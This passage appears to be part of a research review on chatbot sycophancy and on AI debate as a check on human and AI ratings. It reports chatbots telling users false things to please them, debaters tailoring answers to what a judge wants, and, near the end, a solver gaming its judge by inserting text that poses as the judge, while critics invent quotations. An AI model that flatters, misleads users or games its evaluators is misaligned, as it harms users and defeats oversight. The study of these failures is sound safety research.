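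The datasets differed more sharply when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model classified as invalid. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Whether quick ratings favour flattery therefore depends on who gives them, what they are rating and what the instructions ask for.

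Even a modest bias can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the training objective given earlier, in which the new probability of an answer is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time. If correcting answers score one point more instead, agreement will fall to 14%.

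Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, 64 answers agreed with the mistake and 64 corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on these questions and fell on the others. The reward models usually favoured correction, but they favoured agreement often enough to teach models to agree with users' mistakes.

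The same researchers conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions are especially likely to favour answers that agree with them, because they may share the misconception. This has not been tested. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from these people, so if the conjecture is right, having somebody else rate the answer would remove part of the bias before any debate or discussion took place.

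Other evidence suggests that ratings are not the main source of the problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three openly documented model families after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes before preference training. By the end of that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a company keeps training on users' clicks.

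Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models. A remark such as "I think the answer is B" already influenced every model that had only learned to predict text. These models mostly didn't drop an answer they had given when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behavior. For some of those versions, the further training was only supervised fine-tuning, so preference ratings can't be the sole cause.

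Yao and colleagues also point out that a confident model and a hesitant model can give a user's opinion the same weight, yet the confident model will change its answer less often. Suppose a user's remark shifts both models' log-odds by 1.5 towards the wrong answer. A model that favoured the right answer by 1 will switch, while a model that favoured it by 2 will not. Counting only changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic.

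Written standards can bring the bias back even when no user rates the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong about the facts. After 1,000 training steps, small models trained under such rules agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained under rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 random values moved the results in both directions. A panel that deliberates for a month and decides that a chatbot should be "supportive" could still produce a rule with the same fault, so it would be sensible to test the rule on prompts where the user is wrong.

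### Rating an answer after its simulated consequences

Another approach is to let the rater see what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, begin from the observation that someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. They compare two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[U(s)\right]$$

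Here *s* is the state of the world, such as the true features of a television, and *U(s)* is how well things will turn out for the user. The first average uses the user's beliefs after the conversation, *b^H*. The second uses the predictions of a world model, *P^W*, a system that simulates events and need not see the conversation. A chatbot can raise the first average by making the user too optimistic, but it can't bias the world model's predictions through persuasion.

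Liang and colleagues tested this in simulated shops, restaurant guides and course catalogues. In each case the user had a requirement and three options, and the chatbot could see a table of features that the user could not. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, who chose one of the options or none. The same model simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations had been better. This produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing, −1 if the choice failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

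Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the shop has three sets, at $1,850, $1,500 and $1,000, none of them 8K. A model could falsely tell the customer that the cheapest set is 8K, or admit that none of them is.

With immediate feedback, the customer judges the two conversations before learning anything more. She prefers the first because it leaves her with a bargain and the second leaves her with nothing, so the false answer enters the training data as the chosen one.

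With hindsight feedback, the simulation continues. After the false answer, she buys the $1,000 set and learns from the world model's output that it is not 8K, while after the honest answer she buys nothing. She now prefers the honest answer, so the same pair is used in training with the labels reversed. Her true utility is −1 after the false answer and 0 after the honest one. If the two more expensive sets had both been 8K, buying the $1,850 one would have scored 1,500/1,850, or about 0.81.

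The trained chatbots behaved much as this example suggests. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two televisions were 8K, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none were. The table gives average results in the shop for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step described earlier.

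| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When models were trained on immediate feedback, customers reported almost perfect satisfaction, but they would have been better off buying nothing. They fared worse with PPO than with DPO, which fits the idea that a policy generating fresh answers during training can exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly. Training on hindsight feedback made the average purchase worthwhile under both methods, but it also cut satisfaction ratings by more than half. A company that judged its chatbot by those ratings might well have rejected the version that served customers better.

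Real people penalized honesty less. In a study with 200 participants, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Immediately after deciding whether to buy a product, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5 on average. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement. The average rating fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and barely changed for the second, at 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. Regret was measured by whether buyers wanted to return the product, and 64% of those who used the first chatbot did, compared with 23% for the second.

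This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can fail to distinguish good advice from bad. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model supplied all the preferences used in training and people only tested the results. The participants also worked from requirements the researchers gave them, and chose questions from a short menu with prewritten replies. People who decided not to buy learned nothing further, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had put them off a good product.

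### When the simulation is wrong or stops too early

Liang and colleagues also tried a much weaker world model, using the small chatbot's own underlying model to simulate outcomes. PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. This is encouraging, but a television's resolution can be checked in a table. To simulate a resignation, a world model would have to predict the employee's health, her savings and her chances of finding other work without such a table.

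Hindsight feedback also leaves the chatbot one way to exploit the simulator's errors. The chatbot can't change the simulator's predictions, but it can steer users towards choices that the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. If the simulator always predicted that people who resign find a better job within a month, users would rate advice to resign highly in every simulation, and training would reward the chatbot for giving it.

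Predicting how a user will react differs from predicting what will happen to her. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a system that simulates users' engagement from their past ratings and uses the simulated engagement as a training reward. When the researchers changed old five-star ratings to one star, the predicted engagement changed too, which suggests the simulator was using each person's history. They call the simulator a useful proxy and not an oracle. Even a perfect simulator of this kind would reproduce the user's approval, including any approval she would later regret.

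The other difficulty is time. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see *N* steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the rewards in each step lie between *r*_min and *r*_max, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Take monthly steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, so that a whole future is worth at most 10. Six months of consequences leave a possible error of 4.8, and two years leave 0.7. The bound shrinks quickly on paper, but it assumes that raters see what really follows. A simulator has to get all 24 months right.

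Some harms also build up over many conversations. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports in which families describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, social withdrawal and lost sleep, but rarely a single disastrous reply. Such reports can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate a problem for training. If someone exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot over six weeks and ends up isolated, a bad rating at the end doesn't identify which replies contributed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay before feedback grows.

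Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. Providers would have to follow up with real users, and the answers would arrive slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. At that pace, the company would have replaced a model twice by the time it collected six-month ratings.

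## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

A debate takes minutes, so its verdict, unlike a rating given months later, can reach developers while they are still training the model it concerns. This speed is only useful if hearing a debate improves people's judgment. Researchers can test this by asking people a question with a known answer, showing them a debate and asking again.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

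For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges who already had opinions. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68, half of whom broadly accepted the scientific consensus while the other half were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims were true or false, using 121 claims from a dataset whose compilers had checked them against journal articles. People with mainstream views could still judge claims incorrectly. For example, someone who believes in masks could wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

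Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then spent about 11 minutes in a session with GPT-4o. In a debate, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, and the participant could question either over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The models had reference sources to cite in both conditions. Each condition had 448 sessions.

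| Judges | Session | Correct before | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, in which they heard a lone adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap was smaller among sceptics, at 4.7 points, because consultancy made them slightly more accurate but made mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' gap was not statistically significant, and the evidence that the two groups responded differently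 is also weak (p = 0.13).

Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping correct answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate corrected confident judges less often than unsure ones. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence changed it after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence. After a consultancy, 41.9% of the confident judges changed their wrong answer, although the difference from debate could be due to chance.

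The consultancy results depend heavily on how often the consultant was wrong. Judges finished with the correct answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and about 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. These rates combine the figures that Rahman and colleagues report for different kinds of session. If they held, a consultant that was right in 70% of sessions would leave judges as accurate as debate did, and a more reliable one would leave them more accurate. But a developer collecting training labels especially needs raters to notice wrong answers, and most judges who heard a wrong answer defended without opposition accepted it.

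Debate also made people's confidence more informative. The researchers measured this with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where *c* is a judge's confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident adds 0.01 to the sum when right and 0.81 when wrong. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so confidence after a debate was only a little more useful than no information, and confidence after consultancy was misleading. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

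### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical topics, such as exascale computing and the imaging of black holes, on which people were likely to have weaker opinions than on a widely discussed topic like COVID-19. They analysed 507 people's judgements across five experiments. In the main test of debate, 92 people each judged one debate, and another 80 people took part in the consultancy condition.

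One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so judges had to decide which account sounded more plausible.

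Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests). Of the 92 people, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. In the consultancy condition, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even so, consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

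The experiment gives good evidence that debate improved on people's first answers, but much weaker evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy with a lone adviser would. Guessing can't explain the whole improvement. The judges who heard a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the researchers had written false statements to be believable, so the average would have risen if debate had merely made some judges unsure enough to guess. But guessing would also have led many people to abandon correct answers, and only 4 of the 38 who began with one did so. Their final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance between groups this small.

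Another 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed, for example, should find it easier to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions asked before the debate and 58.4% on those asked afterwards. The second figure was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as for people who answered the debated question itself. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to establish that the two were equal. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether one debate would improve a rater's later judgements on related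 answers.

AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers assigned them no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other runs, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false general belief about the topic to start with. Judges given a true belief became slightly more accurate after a debate and those given a false belief slightly less accurate, but neither change was significant. The researchers told the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some judges may just have been following instructions.

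Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. With no assigned character, GPT-4o judged debates correctly 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. It was correct 78.5% of the time when the researchers gave it a human participant's demographic details and beliefs and the debaters knew them too. One difference is that these debaters could cite documents that the judge had not seen, whereas most of the AI judges in the science experiment probably already knew the facts. Carro and colleagues think that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. An opponent with access to the current policy could have given the estate agent decisive evidence that the workplace policy she relied on had lapsed. It would be much less useful to a rater who already knew the policy and had to decide which of two replies was kinder.

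### Panels of judges

A developer who doubts a single judge's verdict could combine the verdicts of several. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had separately judged the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the groups were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest accuracy for human judges in the study.

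Simple arithmetic probably accounts for part of that gain. If each judge is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right with probability 0.43 when *p* = 0.45 and 0.62 when *p* = 0.58. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so a debate that raises individual accuracy from below 50% to above it will look more effective when researchers count majority votes than when they count individual judgments. This calculation assumes that judges err independently, which is doubtful when all three have read the same misleading argument.

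Group discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussion was short and everyone had already read both sides, so they may have had little left to learn from one another.

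Confidence was nevertheless useful for choosing which verdicts to keep. Of the verdicts people gave alone or before a discussion with others, 61.3% were right. Keeping only those given with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75.0% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. The discarded verdicts would also tend to be on questions people found difficult, so a model trained on the remaining labels might learn little about hard questions.

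More troublingly, AI judges who discussed a debate were more likely to give up a correct minority answer than a wrong one. The researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned true beliefs to some copies and false beliefs to others, so that either side could hold a majority of one. The copies read a debate, gave their answers and then discussed it. In panels of three, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Forcing a panel of three to reach consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

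This does not prove that falsehoods were more persuasive. When the researchers allowed for the confidence of the minority judge and of the majority, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not significant (p = 0.22). They also mention that a copy given a false belief may have followed its instructions more stubbornly. In panels made up of different models, incorrect minorities gave way more often than correct ones, and in the seven-judge panels discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of those panels also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped. On this evidence, if a jury consists of copies of one model, collecting their votes separately is safer than letting them confer.

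### What rhetoric can do to a verdict

In the experiments so far, the sides defending the truth and a falsehood had the same instructions about style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side an unfair technique and measured how many more verdicts it won. They publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

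The debates concerned four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and judges saw only the debate, not the story. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in which the researchers rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of a single side to exploit one of four weaknesses:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to a fact from the opening and treats it as the standard against which to weigh everything else.
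- Fallacies: the speaker uses flawed reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two explanations or treating an earlier event as the cause of a later one.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity: the speaker gives a longer case with an additional reason.

The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from that of being right. They planned for 400 participants, with five reading each altered debate and 20 reading each ordinary one. After they excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, 369 remained.

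| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | p-value | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Fallacies | +7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | +7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Verbosity | +11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| All four together | +8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 | not applicable |

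A shift of 8.6 points means that the manipulated side wins about 59 times in 100 when the two cases would otherwise have split the judges evenly. The combined result is fairly strong, but no single technique had a significant effect. Only about 75 people judged debates for each technique, too few to detect a shift of this size reliably.

The average may overstate how well such techniques usually work. Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models and rewrote any debate that failed to move at least one model towards the manipulated side or that moved a model the other way. An optimising debater might do something similar, but the techniques in the sample had therefore already been selected for success. The largest of the four effects, from verbosity, is hard to call purely a bias because the longer arguments included a further relevant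 reason and the facts behind it. Judges who found them more convincing may have been responding to that evidence.

Among judges of altered debates, only 30% correctly identified the biased side afterwards, and only 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants answered these questions after giving their verdicts, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased, so the difference doesn't establish that warning judges about rhetoric would protect them.

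Judges' accuracy may also depend on what they focus on. Of the 242 people who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists that ask judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately. However, some cases may have contained better physical evidence, so a checklist might not raise accuracy by as much.

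Speaking order may also affect verdicts. Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, and that side spoke first in two of the four, so those two mysteries may just have been easier. In an earlier study, discussed below, an AI judge usually favoured the debater who spoke second. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2026 experiments by having both sides write each round at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders.

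Stronger models could make persuasion a bigger risk. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations show that people were moved to act, but not whether they came to believe something true. Debate is supposed to control this persuasive power by letting an equally persuasive opponent reply. The detective study shows that a reply does not always cancel an unfair advantage, even when the debaters are copies of ordinary chat models that follow a script and know nothing about the individual judge.

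The style of argument in Rahman and colleagues' transcripts is more reassuring. Two language models checked the arguments for known persuasion methods and found that GPT-4o relied mostly on conflicting evidence, with very little attempt to build rapport or appeal to emotion. But the researchers had asked GPT-4o to cite sources, and training it to win debates could change how it argues.

### Debates about questions of value

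All the human experiments used questions with a correct answer so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Feedback on chatbots often concerns questions that have no correct answer. For example, it is a fact that the unhappy employee has a mortgage, but whether security should matter more to her than her health depends partly on her values.

Before the science experiment, the same group had studied debates of this kind in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times, asked it again in different words, and discarded any question on which a model was inconsistent. This left 145 questions for which they could say which answer each model leaned towards. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending the answer they leaned towards and sometimes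 the opposite one. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates instead of people.

All four models won more often when they argued in line with their leanings. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, where lying means defending a claim the speaker doesn't believe. A simpler explanation could be that these debaters were often arguing for the answer that the judge, Haiku, already preferred. Haiku tended to choose the same answer to a question whoever was debating, with an average consistency of about 85% in debates, and chat models could have similar leanings because companies train them in similar ways. Although the debaters won less often when they argued against their leanings, another model rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant when it compared individual arguments without being told who had written them.

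Another part of the experiment is more directly relevant to flattery. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose which side to defend and described a judge who was likely to disagree with it. For a model that put duty before retribution, for instance, they described a vindictive judge. The models frequently switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely abandoned their own leaning when they had no description of the judge. In the original debate design, debaters choose their own answers, so one that knows its judge could begin by telling the judge what they want to hear. Its opponent could still attack the answer, but on a question of value there may be no fact to settle the argument.

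A verdict on such a question shows the developer which case one judge found stronger. That may be worth recording, especially if the debate reminded the judge of a consideration they had overlooked. But it isn't evidence that the other answer was wrong, and no experiment described here shows that people's value judgements improve after an AI debate.

### Using these verdicts as training labels

The answers that participants gave before each debate differ somewhat from a thumbs-up, because no AI had said anything yet, whereas a chatbot user reacts to a fluent answer that nobody has challenged. Consultancy is a closer equivalent, and Carro and colleagues describe it as simulating the signal used in RLHF. The comparison is still imperfect, because a consultant argues over several rounds for an assigned side, which is wrong half the time. In ordinary use, a chatbot is often right, and its user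 may click within seconds.

The experiments also lack some comparisons that a developer would want. None gave people a neutral summary of the evidence for the same amount of time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from opposition and how much from reading relevant facts on both sides. None tested whether asking more people for quick answers would work better. Rahman and colleagues' participants were right 63.2% of the time before a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three people would be right 69% of the time, about as good as one verdict after an 11-minute debate. But real errors are not independent, because some claims mislead almost everybody, and on the science questions a vote among first answers would have been worse than a guess. Debate is likely to be most useful on questions that mislead most people, because extra raters would repeat the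 same mistake.

The debaters were instructed to argue well but not trained on the judges' verdicts. Such training would reinforce any technique that sways judges, whether or not the debater using it is telling the truth. When two copies of a model learn the same technique, their advantages may partly cancel out, leaving the judge with two arguments that are harder to follow. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debates test average performance, not the worst case, in which a debater finds the false claim that judges are least able to reject.

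Nobody trained a model on the verdicts from these experiments. Seven more correct answers per hundred should improve a set of labels, but the benefit depends on which errors remain. A reward model can average over many random errors, but if judges consistently prefer the longer argument, it will learn that preference too, and training on more debates will only make it learn the preference more precisely.

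## Training experiments that use debate verdicts as the reward

Several research groups have trained models on debate verdicts to find out whether the models learn to argue soundly or only to sway the judge. The groups all used language models as judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people could give.

In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One copy of the model defended the right answer, and the other defended a tempting wrong one. The model wrote alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to give the ones that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side, whether or not that side was right. After training, the judge picked the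 right answer about 4 percentage points more often. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge, the consultant became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve in the same way.

These debaters didn't choose which answer they defended, so the result is about how well the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It doesn't show whether training improves a model's own answers, which is mostly what a chatbot developer wants to know.

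### A single training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind and published the results in August. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the judgements instead of people. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The policy played both a solver and a critic, with a different prompt for each role. A training step went as follows:

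1. The solver reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, since its verdict can vary.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes that it wins. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
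5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If another attempt at the same problem wins only two votes, it earns 0.25, and training moves the solver towards the first attempt. The critic learns in the same way. If a different critique of the first solution leaves the solver with only three votes, that critique earns 0.625, so training favours it over the one that earned 0.25. The reward is the same whether the critic found a real mistake or merely sounded alarming.

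For each problem, the researchers chose either the solver or the critic at random, kept any earlier text fixed, and sampled several responses from that role. About half of each batch therefore trained the solver and half the critic. The reward did not use the correct answer.

They compared this with a single-player baseline, in which the judge read the solution without a critique. In a further run, an automatic check against the correct answer replaced the judge, which showed roughly how much the policy could improve with a perfect reward.

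In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep only the solver's first response when people use the model, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

### Why the researchers used mathematics

Mathematics problems with an answer key can be graded without a debate, but they were useful because Kenton and colleagues could hide the key during training and use it afterwards to check whether the model's answers had improved. Advice to the unhappy employee has no such key. If the advice earned higher and higher rewards, it might be improving or the model might be getting better at fooling the judge, and nobody could tell which from the rewards alone.

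To tell these apart, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (p - q)\sqrt{\frac{C\,W}{A\,R}}$$

Here *p* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and *A* and *R* are the numbers of answers the judge accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

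For example, suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.73, and the solver's average reward is 0.75. Now suppose the solver learns to present its answers more persuasively, and the judge accepts all 75 correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.95 and the MCC falls to 0.40, although the solver gets no more problems right. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers.

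The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers wanted a judge weaker than the model it was judging because a company may one day use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one.

### Accuracy and judge hacking during training

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

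With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of an answer key:

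$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

This percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from one training run, with a 95% interval that extends down to about 76%. If the true figure were 76%, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. The baseline combines three runs, and the debate result combines four with slightly different critic settings. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

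The stability of training with debate matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. A developer could stop the baseline run at 72.6% only by knowing when accuracy had peaked, which requires the answer key that a judge is supposed to replace. Without one, the developer would see rewards still rising and continue training while the model got worse. Comparing the two peaks therefore favors the baseline. With debate, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly over the length of these runs.

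The researchers don't know why debate levelled off below 77.3%, but one experiment offers a clue. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict instead. It could apparently recognise mistakes that it struggled to make the judge accept. The task may have made this harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and not the reasoning. Exposing a faulty step doesn't show that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to work through the problem itself.

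Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The critic has to generate text too, and the software is more complicated. When one model plays both roles, learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

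### Weaker judges, extra rounds and paired answers

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than fifty words. The solver hacked this judge faster. A single critique slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, training with the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding the rebuttal did not help.

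The exchanges themselves became worse. In the single-critique debates with the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic in turn. Surprisingly, the rebuttal still helped, although the judge did focus more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

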